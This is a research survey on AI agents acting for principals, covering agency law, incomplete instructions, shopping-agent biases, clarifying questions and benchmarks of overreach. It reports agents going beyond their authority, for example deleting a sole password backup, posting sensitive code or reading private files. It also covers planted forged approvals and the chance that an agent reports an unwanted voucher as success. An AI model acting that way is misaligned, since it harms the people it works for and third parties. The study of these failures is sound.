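# Software agents that act for people: how they depart from what was asked, and what this does to third parties and institutions

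## Software agents, their principals and the people they deal with

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for someone. Today it is usually a language model (a program that has learned to write text from large amounts of existing text) with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Anyone else the agent deals with or affects is a third party, such as a shop, an airline, a landlord or a court clerk. The company that builds or runs the agent is its provider, and is usually not the principal. Most of these terms come from the law on people who act for others, which fits software only in part.

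Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and a traveller who paid €240 for her seat tells her agent, "Get my money back for the cancelled flight." The agent can read her email, log in to her airline account, send messages in her name and use her bank card. The traveller is the principal. The airline is a third party, and so is the public complaints office that hears disputes between passengers and airlines. The firm whose agent she subscribes to is the provider.

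If she had put the same problem to a chatbot that only answers, she would have got a draft letter and perhaps a note on passengers' rights, and the airline would have heard nothing until she sent something herself. *AI Agents and the Law*, by the computer scientist Riedl and the law professor Desai (2025), distinguishes systems that act from those that only produce text. A text-only system can still mislead or defame, but a person has to read the output and act on it, which reduces the harm. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) gives the example of phishing, in which fake messages trick people out of their passwords. An agent can run a phishing campaign itself, while a chatbot can explain how to do it.

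The technical step from chatbot to agent is fairly small. Kolt describes three things that developers add to a language model. Planning splits a large task into smaller ones. Memory stores information outside the model for the program to retrieve when needed. Tool use lets the model call other software, often through an application programming interface (API), which one program uses to send requests to another. The agent then runs in a loop, where it acts, takes in the result and selects its next action.

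The principal hands over more with each addition. Ordinary software needs a click for each step. With agents, users delegate "outcomes, not just clicks", according to *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. The paper gives the example of a request to reschedule an afternoon's meetings around a dentist's appointment. From that one sentence, the agent has to work out whose calendars to check, what to write to whom and which new times to propose.

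### Three kinds of authority

When one person acts for another, a court has to decide how far the first could commit the second. In the United States, the usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a digest of case law that judges and legislators treat as authoritative. It defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent's authority then determines what the agent may do.

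Express authority is the authority the principal has stated. Riedl and Desai imagine someone who tells an assistant to send a document by courier, to arrive by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. A $95 service is within the instruction. If the assistant spends $150 without authority for the extra $50, the assistant owes that $50.

Implied authority is what the agent can reasonably infer from the task. The test is whether a reasonable person in the same position, with the same knowledge, would have believed that the employer consented. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who is handed an urgent document at three in the afternoon. It must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and the employer gets on the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100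 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so, given the hurry and the silence about price. Open Casebook, a free legal textbook, illustrates the limit of implied authority with a car repair. Someone who asks for new brakes need not mention the half-inch socket, but has not authorised a research laboratory for braking technology.

An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. Suppose a café owner has for years let her assistant order beans from one wholesaler. On Monday she tells the assistant to stop but forgets to tell the wholesaler. On Tuesday the assistant orders twenty kilos, and the owner has to pay. Under the rules of the American Law Institute, apparent authority can outlast actual authority (express and implied) for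 as long as the third party reasonably believes the agent still has it. A stranger who merely claims to buy for the café has no apparent authority, because the owner has said or done nothing to support the claim.

The assistant's order on Tuesday is overreach, an action outside the authority the principal gave, but the wholesaler can still enforce it against the café owner. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, third parties could never rely on an agent, and delegation would lose most of its use. Disclosure rules also protect third parties. An agent who conceals that there is a principal, or who the principal is, becomes a party to the contract, because the seller could rely only on the agent's credit. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who try to escape a contract typically argue that no agency relationship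 existed or that the agent exceeded its authority.

### What a human agent owes

An agent with authority also has duties to the principal. Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the task. If you give a buyer $10,000 to get a hundred widgets and the buyer finds them for $9,000, the buyer may not bill you for the full $10,000 and keep the difference. Obedience means staying within actual authority and following lawful instructions. Care means acting with the competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, and more is expected of an agent with special skills. Disclosure means passing on facts that the principal would want to have or that matter to the job.

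Loyalty matters most in situations the agent's instructions don't cover. A principal can't list in advance everything an agent should refrain from doing, and a general duty to serve her interests means she doesn't have to try. Economists study the same difficulty as the principal–agent problem. Its costs, as Kolt sets out, include the divergence between what the principal wants and what the agent does, and the expense of monitoring the agent. The agent nearly always has information the principal lacks, about its abilities before it starts work and about its conduct afterwards.

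Some of these duties can be tested by software. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a standard set of tasks for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, expresses five of them as events that a program can look for in the record of a negotiation, such as the agent accepting terms worse than its principal's limit or revealing that limit. The benchmark also counts how often an agent reaches a deal, but this figure comes with a warning that it measures none of the duties. An agent that always reaches a deal may simply be giving in to the other side.

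### Why software is not a legal agent

A program that passes such a test is still not an agent in the legal sense and owes its user no duty. Kleinberger (2011), a law textbook, excludes machines and computer programs even where they serve as go-betweens, and the Restatement's commentary describes programs as tools of the people who use them. An agency relationship requires consent, which a program cannot legally give. The penalties that keep human agents honest also have no effect on a program, because it has no money, licence or liberty to lose. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable.

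Some scholars do not accept the exclusion. Kolt notes that the commentary qualifies it with the words "at present" and cites a single article in support. He lists Matthew Scherer among those on the other side. Scherer argues that agency law already allows for intelligent agents who depart from what their principals expected. Anthony Bellia replies, in effect, that a relationship with a bot would not be recognisable as one between "principal" and "agent". Simon Chesterman's objection seems the hardest to answer. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so the more independently a program behaved, the more easily its user could avoid liability for what it did. The exclusion still stands in present law, and most people now writing about software agents, including Kolt, use agency law to think about the problems rather than as a rule that decides cases.

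Ordinary users have less reason to know this, and the word "agent" can mislead them. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, people take a conversational program for their own representative, but any legal duties fall on the company that deploys it. The traveller would make this mistake if she claimed her refund through the assistant on the airline's website and assumed it represented her. It might be as polite as her own assistant, but its principal would be the airline, and she would be the third party.

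People also expect software to be more loyal than a human, because it has no interests of its own. But the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all shape what it does, and the user's instructions do not always take priority. Users also cannot rely on fiduciary duties (the duties of someone in a position of trust), because contracts can modify them and providers' terms of service often limit the remedies. *Agents Aren't Agents* is a position paper and does not measure how many users hold these beliefs. Its account of who steers an agent is better supported, because it rests on how companies build these systems.

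Desai and Riedl are more hopeful about these differences. They hold that engineers can bind software more tightly than the law binds people, so a program has much less room than a human agent to withhold something it ought to report to the principal. Kolt is more doubtful about disclosure, because it remains an open scientific question how to establish what a model "knows" and whether it reports that accurately. The two views concern different kinds of report. A provider can log every payment and message an agent sends, but the log may not show what the agent failed to notice or why it chose one seller over another.

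### From the 1990s to agents with bank cards

Researchers were building software agents long before language models could run them. In 1995 Pattie Maes, a pioneer of the field, defined autonomous agents as systems that sense and act on their own in a complex, changing environment to achieve the goals people designed them for. Programs of the time helped users browse the web or travelled across networks to collect information from other machines. Lawyers were already writing articles in the 1990s about whether computers could make contracts and whether an artificial intelligence could be a legal person.

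In *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (1998), Heckman and Wobbrock warned designers by describing three mishaps. A consultant's agent damages a client's server, and the consultant blames the developers. "Stockbroker Stanley", an on-screen adviser in a fine suit that can also buy shares, gives terrible advice, and thousands of people lose money. A housekeeping agent refuses a hacker's command to delete every file, then accepts the same command once it has been given a harmless-looking name.

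They warned that courts had not accepted "my agent did it" as a defence, and they expected injured or embarrassed users to blame the designers. They also noted that an agent often needed all its user's access rights to work, and that asking her permission at every step would be impractical. Much of this still seems current, but the travelling programs that worried them most are less central now, since today's agents mostly stay where they are and work through a browser or an API.

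The range of possible behaviour has changed more. Desai and Riedl explain that an engineer could in principle list an older agent's responses and trace an error to its source, whereas no such list exists for an agent built on a language model. AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Users could tell it to research a market, build a website or order a takeaway, though it was unreliable and needed their consent for certain actions. Anthropic released an agent that operates a computer in October 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled through websites to buy groceries and book flights. Within weeks a journalist reported that Operator had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs.

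Figures on present use are patchy, and it is uncertain how many people let an agent spend their money. Desai and Riedl (2026) collect several indirect figures. According to the consultancy McKinsey, close to 55% of consumers use generative AI to shop, but this includes people who only ask it for advice. CBS News reported in April 2026 that only 2% of households paid for a generative-AI subscription, compared with 25% for streaming. That count excludes free accounts and employers' licences. Programming is further along. Routine delegation is well documented at one software company, Anthropic, which says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026.

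### Where the refund can go wrong

The traveller's eight words leave room for trouble at seven points:

- The agent may count a travel voucher as "money back" and accept one when she wanted cash.
- It may cancel her return flight or threaten a lawsuit to speed things up, though she allowed neither.
- It may pass her claim to a company that keeps a quarter of the refund, because that company pays the provider for customers.
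- The airline may be unable to tell whether a message in her name comes from her, from her agent or from a thief.
- If the airline answers through an agent of its own, the two programs may record a settlement that she and the airline understand differently.
- The complaints office may find her complaint among thousands of long, fluent ones that other people's agents filed the same week.
- If the refund goes to the wrong account, she, the airline or the provider will have to bear the loss.

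## How an agent misreads what its principal wants

If the traveller's agent accepts a €240 voucher when she wanted cash, it has probably stayed within its authority, because a voucher for the full fare is one way of settling the claim. Her request was an under-specified instruction, meaning that it left open a choice the agent had to make in order to act, and the agent chose wrongly.

### From goal to plan

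Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide delegation to an AI system into three steps. The principal works out her goal, she conveys it to the agent, and the agent turns it into actions. Intent can get lost at each step. In their example of a badly conveyed goal, Tim is getting ready for a night out and tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon", meaning his brother. His brother is listed as "Jonathan", so the assistant calls and wakes his boss at 11 p.m. In another example, Ted has a clear goal, a program that screens job applicants without racial bias, and he leaves race out of the training data to achieve it. The program learns to use names, addresses and universities that correlate with race, and its choices are biased anyway.

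An agent built on a language model also has to fill in whatever the request leaves out before it can plan. The traveller may not have decided whether she would take a €300 voucher over €240 in cash, or she may have decided on cash but typed only "my money back". The agent then has to decide how long to wait for an answer, and whether to send a friendly reminder or a formal complaint to an airline she flies with every month. Even if it gets all of that right, it may use the wrong form or miss a deadline.

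A principal could write down everything she wants, but then she would lose most of the benefit of delegating. Korinek and Balwit point out that people delegate because the agent has more time, knowledge or skill than they do, and the agent can only use these if it has some freedom to decide.

### Why instructions stay incomplete

In economics, a complete contingent contract specifies what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can hardly ever write one. They cannot foresee every circumstance, and working out terms for unlikely ones is not worth the effort. Some conditions are also too vague to describe or impossible for a court to check. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not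 cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

People sometimes leave a term open on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later. The traveller might reasonably want to see the airline's first offer before deciding about vouchers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard gaps in reward functions, the numerical scores that steer a system's training, as routine and largely unavoidable. In their example, a robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it. Custom and law add implied terms to her contract, and she expects to lose money, damage her reputation or be embarrassed if she ignores them.

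Today's agents are better placed than that robot because they have learned from a great deal of text in which people object to broken vases. That is enough for ordinary cases, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe cases in which the usual rule fails. The boxes may hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, so that nobody cares about the vase. Or those same people may consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would hurt their recovery. The right answer depends on the people involved, so an agent can't work it out from general knowledge about vases alone.

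In the refund case, too, an agent can learn from shared norms that "money back" usually means money and that a first message should be polite. But it can't learn from them whether this traveller would prefer a larger voucher today to cash in three months, or how much of the airline's goodwill she would risk for a faster payment. Goodwill is also easy to neglect because it is hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the finding from the economics of incentives that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, as when schools pay teachers by test scores. If a developer trains refund agents on the amount recovered and the days taken, the agents may likewise put less effort into being polite.

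### What shopping agents do with an open choice

Researchers can observe how an agent fills a gap by giving it no preferences and varying the features of the options. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, did this with a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked the agent to pick something good for a typical person. For each of eight product types, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the changes were random, a consistent link between a feature and the agent's choices meant that the feature influenced those choices.

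All three main models favoured products in the top row, but the columns they favoured differed. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

To compare such effects, Allouah and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's score, and a higher score makes selection more likely. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row adds 1.045, and price subtracts 1.612 times its natural logarithm. A seller who moves up to the top row can therefore multiply the price by about 1.9 (e^(1.045/1.612)) before losing the advantage. The table gives the corresponding figure for each model, along with the effect of labels and ratings on a product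 that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that cancels a move to the top row | about 100% | about 100% | about 17% |

An agent has some reason to favour products with a high rating or the shop's own recommendation, since both carry information. Position is also informative in many real shops, which put popular goods first. Favouring a particular column is harder to defend, since the models would be unlikely to disagree so much about which one to favour if it indicated something about the product.

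People have such habits too, but theirs seem weaker. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran over 80,000 trials in which 17 models each chose between two similar products in a web shop. In some trials, the researchers added a sentence under a product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people made the same kind of choice, 50 times each. Viewing order shifted the people's choices by 4 percentage points, ratings by 5, price by 9.4 and the added sentences by 9.9. Some agents' choices shifted by more than 90 points. The human sample is small, but that can't explain so large a difference.

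Adding one sentence to a product's description can let a seller charge more for it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added a sentence to one of two matched products and then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, they found six kinds of sentence that each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices. The price premium that cancelled this advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the largest premiums went to a product whose description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, while its rival's description stated the same return rate by saying that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it.

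Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and the exact figures probably do not apply to current ones. Results differed even between versions of the same model. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a principal who had learned the preview's quirks would have had to learn those of the new version.

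None of these choices went against an instruction, because the agents had been given no preferences to follow. When Allouah and colleagues stated a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models they tested made almost no mistakes. Telling the agent to put price first also made it much more sensitive to price, but telling it to ignore a product's position hardly helped. Apparently, a principal can more easily correct an agent's guess about her preferences than remove a bias unrelated to them.

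### Whether agents notice a missing fact and ask

An agent that does not know whether its principal wants cash or a voucher could ask her, but not every gap in the instructions calls for a question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) distinguishes gaps that make the task fail, gaps that lead to a valid but unintended result, and harmless gaps. If she wanted cash, a voucher would be a valid but unintended result, and the agent would probably report it as a success.

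In that study, three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information, and each had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, they were on average about halfway through the work. By then, an agent handling a refund might already have written to the airline.

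*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how incomplete requests affect agents' work. It used 48 computer tasks, each written in one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. For instance, a request to count the lines in a file became an ambiguous request for "a suitable summary", or named the file without saying what result was wanted. Five models ran every version in four different harnesses, the programs that supply a model's context and run its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

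With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Success fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. Missing restrictions mostly led to a different kind of failure, in which the agents took actions nobody had requested. The success rates for ambiguous and missing goals somewhat understate how well the agents did, because nobody answered their questions, and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was counted as failing. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had brought complete information, success would have been 31.6% with an ambiguous goal and 36.6% with a missing one, still less than half the rate with complete instructions.

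Answers did not make more difference because the agents seldom asked questions. In three of the harnesses, they asked in about one incomplete run in ten. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same models asked in 26.6%. Whether an agent asks the traveller a question may therefore depend as much on the software her provider has put around the model as on the model itself.

Asking also helps only if the agent asks a good question. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 43 planning problems. In one, the agent arranges door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Its records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but the person in charge knows that today it is 10:00. She also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan.

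The researchers defined the value of a hidden fact in terms of the loss an agent risks by not asking about it. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. The value of a fact is the minimum, over all plans x, of max(L₀(x), L₁(x)), where L₀ and L₁ are the plan's losses without and with the fact. An agent that doesn't ask does best to pick the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and the value of asking is the loss it still risks with that plan. If one plan is best either way, the value is zero, even if the fact affects the result. In a problem about blending sweets, for example, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so a question about it is wasted. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so asking about it has value.

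Tang and colleagues ran each model twice, once with every fact supplied and once with some facts hidden unless the model asked for them. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, had an average loss of 0.03 with every fact supplied and 0.60 when it had to ask. Its first plan was unworkable on 58% of the problems. GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked less than one question per problem, produced an unworkable first plan on 98%. The three models that asked regularly uncovered the facts that mattered only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the decoys. On a set of larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about eleven questions per problem and still uncovered only 37% of the facts it needed.

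These results probably make agents look worse than they would with a real dispatcher. The test allowed only questions about a particular object, so an agent that asked "any other constraints?" learned nothing, while most people would have answered. But real people were less helpful than researchers tend to assume when an agent proposed a wrong plan. When 19 volunteers played the person in charge, 43% of their replies to such a plan rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. An ordinary simulated user withheld that fact in only 7% of replies. A benchmark that relies on simulated users may therefore overstate how well agents recover from a wrong plan.

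One explanation for the poor questions, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), is that developers train language models mainly to answer, not to judge when they lack information, so the models fall back on safe, generic questions. Telling them to ask does not seem to be enough. When Li, Wu and Meng tried this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the models either asked about every request or asked too vaguely to recover the missing information. Their remedy is to reward two skills separately during training. The first reward depends on how much the user's reply to a question raises the probability of the correct answer. The second, which can be negative, depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so that the model also learns when not to ask.

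### Undecided principals, wrong guesses and missing skill

The same bad result can have different causes, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others. If the agent guessed wrongly about something the traveller already knew, a question or a stored preference would have helped. If it knew she wanted cash but sent the claim to the wrong department, more questions would only have annoyed her. In that case, the agent needed a better model, a better tool or a person to take over.

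The comparison by Tang and colleagues tells these two apart by giving the agent all the facts and checking whether it still fails. On the easy and medium problems, all four models made almost no errors once they had complete information, so their earlier errors came from facts they had not found out. On most of the larger problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 even with complete information, so asking more questions would not have prevented it. Some shopping errors also come from a lack of skill. When Allouah and colleagues offered otherwise identical products and made one slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time, even though an agent can assume without asking that a shopper would rather pay less for the same product.

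If the traveller has not made up her mind, she has no preference for the agent to discover. Asking "cash or voucher?" before the airline has replied may get an answer she later regrets. The agent would be more useful if it came back with the actual offers, say €240 in eight weeks or a €300 voucher today, and let her choose. This is the planned renegotiation that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. Like asking for permission, it takes up her time, which she hired the agent to save. There is little evidence on how well agents handle undecided people. Huang and colleagues fixed the intended result of each task in advance, as did Tang and colleagues, and the shopping experiments had no user who could form a preference along the way.

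### Whether better models will infer intent

Many of these failures may disappear as models improve. The evidence for this is fairly good where what the instruction leaves out is common knowledge. In the shopping tests, each newer generation made fewer mistakes with plain instructions and small price differences. Korinek and Balwit's 2022 claim that AI systems would probably not resolve ambiguities by common sense now looks too pessimistic. A current model with access to Tim's contacts and a clock could probably work out which Jon he meant.

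The evidence is weaker when the missing information is private. A stronger model does seem to help, since GPT-6.1 Sol asked more and lost less than the other three models in its test, which all belong to "Flash" lines, the name companies give to their faster and cheaper versions. But it could solve nearly all of the problems when it had the facts, and it still failed on most of them when it had to find the facts out. It could not have learned that a vehicle was due back at ten by reasoning better about routes.

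How well an agent performs with complete instructions is also a poor guide to how well it performs with incomplete ones. Of the five models Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and last on average when something was missing. The order stayed the same after the researchers accounted for the questions the agents had asked.

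Access to more information about the principal could narrow the gap. An agent that reads the traveller's email might find that she turned down a voucher last year and infer that she wants cash. The inference would be wrong if she now wants the voucher for a spring flight to visit her sister but has not yet written to anyone about the trip.

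## Actions beyond the authority given

Suppose the airline does not reply, and the traveller's agent cancels her return flight to put pressure on it. The job she gave the agent includes choosing between cash and a voucher, but not cancelling the flight. The airline's website still accepts the cancellation, because the agent logged in with her password and the site checks nothing else.

An agent's authority covers what it may do, which can be less than its technical access allows. In ordinary office software the two mostly match, because an administrator decides in advance who can open which file. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language-model agent receives its authority mostly in plain language, which is often ambiguous. Its access is usually much wider than its authority. For example, a traveller who gives an agent full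 access to her mailbox so that it can find one booking also makes it able to delete every message.

Overreach can matter even when nobody loses anything. Zhang, Li and colleagues imagine a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the deleted emails were only promotions. She was partly lucky, because the agent might have deleted something she needed. She can no longer assume that it will only make suggestions when that is all she asks for, and she may have to answer at work for what it does in her name. Overreach can also affect third parties. An airline that receives a cancellation from a traveller's account will probably assume she made it and may resell the seat, whoever bears the loss.

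An agent has implied authority to take some actions the principal never mentioned, so those actions are not overreach. Measuring overreach requires deciding where implied authority ends, and researchers have set that limit in different places.

### A test built from real cases

Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a contract with three parts: the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In one case, a user asks an agent to find out why some code does not compile and to consult a forum about it. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. In the test run, it posts a reply containing sensitive code, then completes the task by reporting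 the correct fix.

The researchers' benchmark, AuthorizationBench, scores task completion and overreach separately. A run completes the task if it meets at least one of the criteria, and it counts as overreach if it includes at least one of the listed actions. The researchers made further tasks by changing one feature of a case at a time, such as the field of work, which brought the total to 286. Four models attempted every task in three harnesses, with the amount of reasoning before acting set once to low and once to high, for a total of 6,864 runs.

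The test environment does not block unauthorised actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. Another model plays the principal, replying only when the agent contacts it and refusing any unauthorised action the agent proposes. By contrast, *ScopeBench* (2026), a test for agents that look for security holes, places the goal of all 30 scenarios outside the permitted area. The agent must either give up or overreach, so the rates of overreach are an upper bound for situations where a permitted route exists.

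In AuthorizationBench, agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. Rates across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning setting and harness ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Overreach was about as common in runs that completed the task (1,209 of 6,327, or 19.1%). In a few runs, the agent overreached and still failed the task. In one, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. It searched the user's home directory instead, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps.

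Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Their benchmark doesn't support that conclusion, because every task in it is based on a documented failure and includes a pressure that might lead the agent to overstep. Ordinary tasks would presumably lead to less overreach. The benchmark could also undercount, since it includes only the actions listed for each task and misses any other overreach. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often agents overreach in daily life.

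Even with a list, the boundary can be unclear. In one task, the principal wants some performance dates sent to a booking agent, and the software agent also sends the venues, cities and ticket tier. A human reviewer classed this as overreach, but the model used to judge the runs did not. Their verdicts matched on 97 of the 100 runs they both judged.

### Reasoning, pressure and questions

The table shows how often agents overreached in AuthorizationBench under different conditions.

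| Conditions compared | Overreach in the first | Overreach in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action causes direct harm, or does not (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions and ordinary pressures (87 matched pairs) | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the principal before finishing, or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

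More reasoning made no overall difference to the rate of overreach. For particular combinations of model and harness, the rate rose or fell by up to about six percentage points, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Agents were also not reliably more careful when the unauthorised action would have leaked private data or lost money. Of all the overreach, 36.6% occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm, so a safety test that measures only damage would miss it.

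The malicious instructions were texts planted by third parties, such as a forged approval. The ordinary pressures included vague requests, urgent-looking items next to the agent's assigned item, and permitted procedures that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. All four models overreached more under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions, although for GLM 5.3 the difference could be due to chance. This is probably because developers train models to distrust planted commands, whereas a shortcut looks like part of the job.

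Agents that consulted the principal overreached less often, and their odds of overreaching were still 40% lower after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning setting and type of task. This correlation may not mean that consulting reduces overreach, because the agents themselves decided when to ask, and an agent cautious enough to ask may also be more cautious in other ways. In addition, the simulated principal always refused the unauthorised action, while a busy person might approve it without reading the message properly.

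### When the prompt states the limits

A principal could try to prevent overreach by writing down what the agent may touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programming agents. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Of four agents given this request, three deleted the backup.

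Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one included a passage stating what the user consented to. They ran both in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Removing the passage raised the rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The usual effect is probably smaller. In a larger set of scenarios that also varied the wording, files and distractions, it shrank to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. Results on the 76 scenarios were also unstable: without the passage, a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, overreached in 21.1% of runs on one occasion and 6.6% on another. The experiment still matters for test design because real users seldom list what is off limits. A benchmark whose prompts do so measures whether agents can follow a list and may miss how badly they infer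 the limits for themselves.

The software around the model mattered more. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask whether it should continue. Stopping to ask did not seem to leave more work unfinished, as OpenHands had a slightly higher average completion rate. The overreach rates come from an automatic check that was somewhat too strict. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer confirmed about three quarters of the cases it had flagged as overreach, and all the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

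AuthorizationBench also included OpenHands but found almost no difference between harnesses, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang, Li and colleagues gave all three harnesses the same tools, while Qu and colleagues compared finished products that differ in when they stop to ask.

### The right action on the wrong object

An agent that has permission to delete something may delete the wrong thing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 maintenance jobs such as deleting old versions of code or silencing an alarm. Each job has 32 versions, making 2,208 prompts that vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

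How precisely the prompt identified the target mattered most. When the prompt named the target exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the prompt used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it could have spread through a shared system.

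Agents also exceeded the required scope more often when working on settings that many programs share, such as those that route traffic or manage capacity. They did so in 59.8% to 77.2% of runs, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on other kinds of system. A change to a shared setting can affect far more than the object the user had in mind.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports in its abstract that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs in which the agent acted had at least one violation, depending on the model and harness. The range is 27.0% to 46.3% when runs in which the agent asked, refused or simply stopped are included. In both cases, the researchers had deliberately made the prompts vague, and the agents could act without anyone's confirmation.

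Implied authority can cover a reasonable guess, so not every wrong guess in UnderSpecBench would be overreach in the legal sense. But the agent could have stopped to ask, unlike the hurried assistant in Desai and Riedl's courier example, and that makes an irreversible guess much harder to defend.

### Looking up more than the request needs

An agent can also overreach by reading more data than a request requires, which is easy to miss because reading changes nothing. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this with 720 requests in eight fields that involve private data, including banking and healthcare. They divided the number of tools an agent called by the smallest number sufficient for the request.

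Suppose a customer asks a banking agent to check her balance. The agent needs only one call, for the balance of her current account. If it also retrieves her savings details and her transaction history, it has made three calls, and the ratio of calls made to calls needed is 3. A ratio of 1 does not guarantee a good result, because an agent that retrieved only the transaction history would score 1 without having looked up the balance. The researchers therefore also recorded the share of needed tools that the agent called, which here would be zero.

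Average ratios for the seven models ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for its successor, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 seems to have scored low partly because it skipped tools it needed. All the models called few unnecessary tools when requests were precise, but the average ratio rose to 2.7 when requests were vague.

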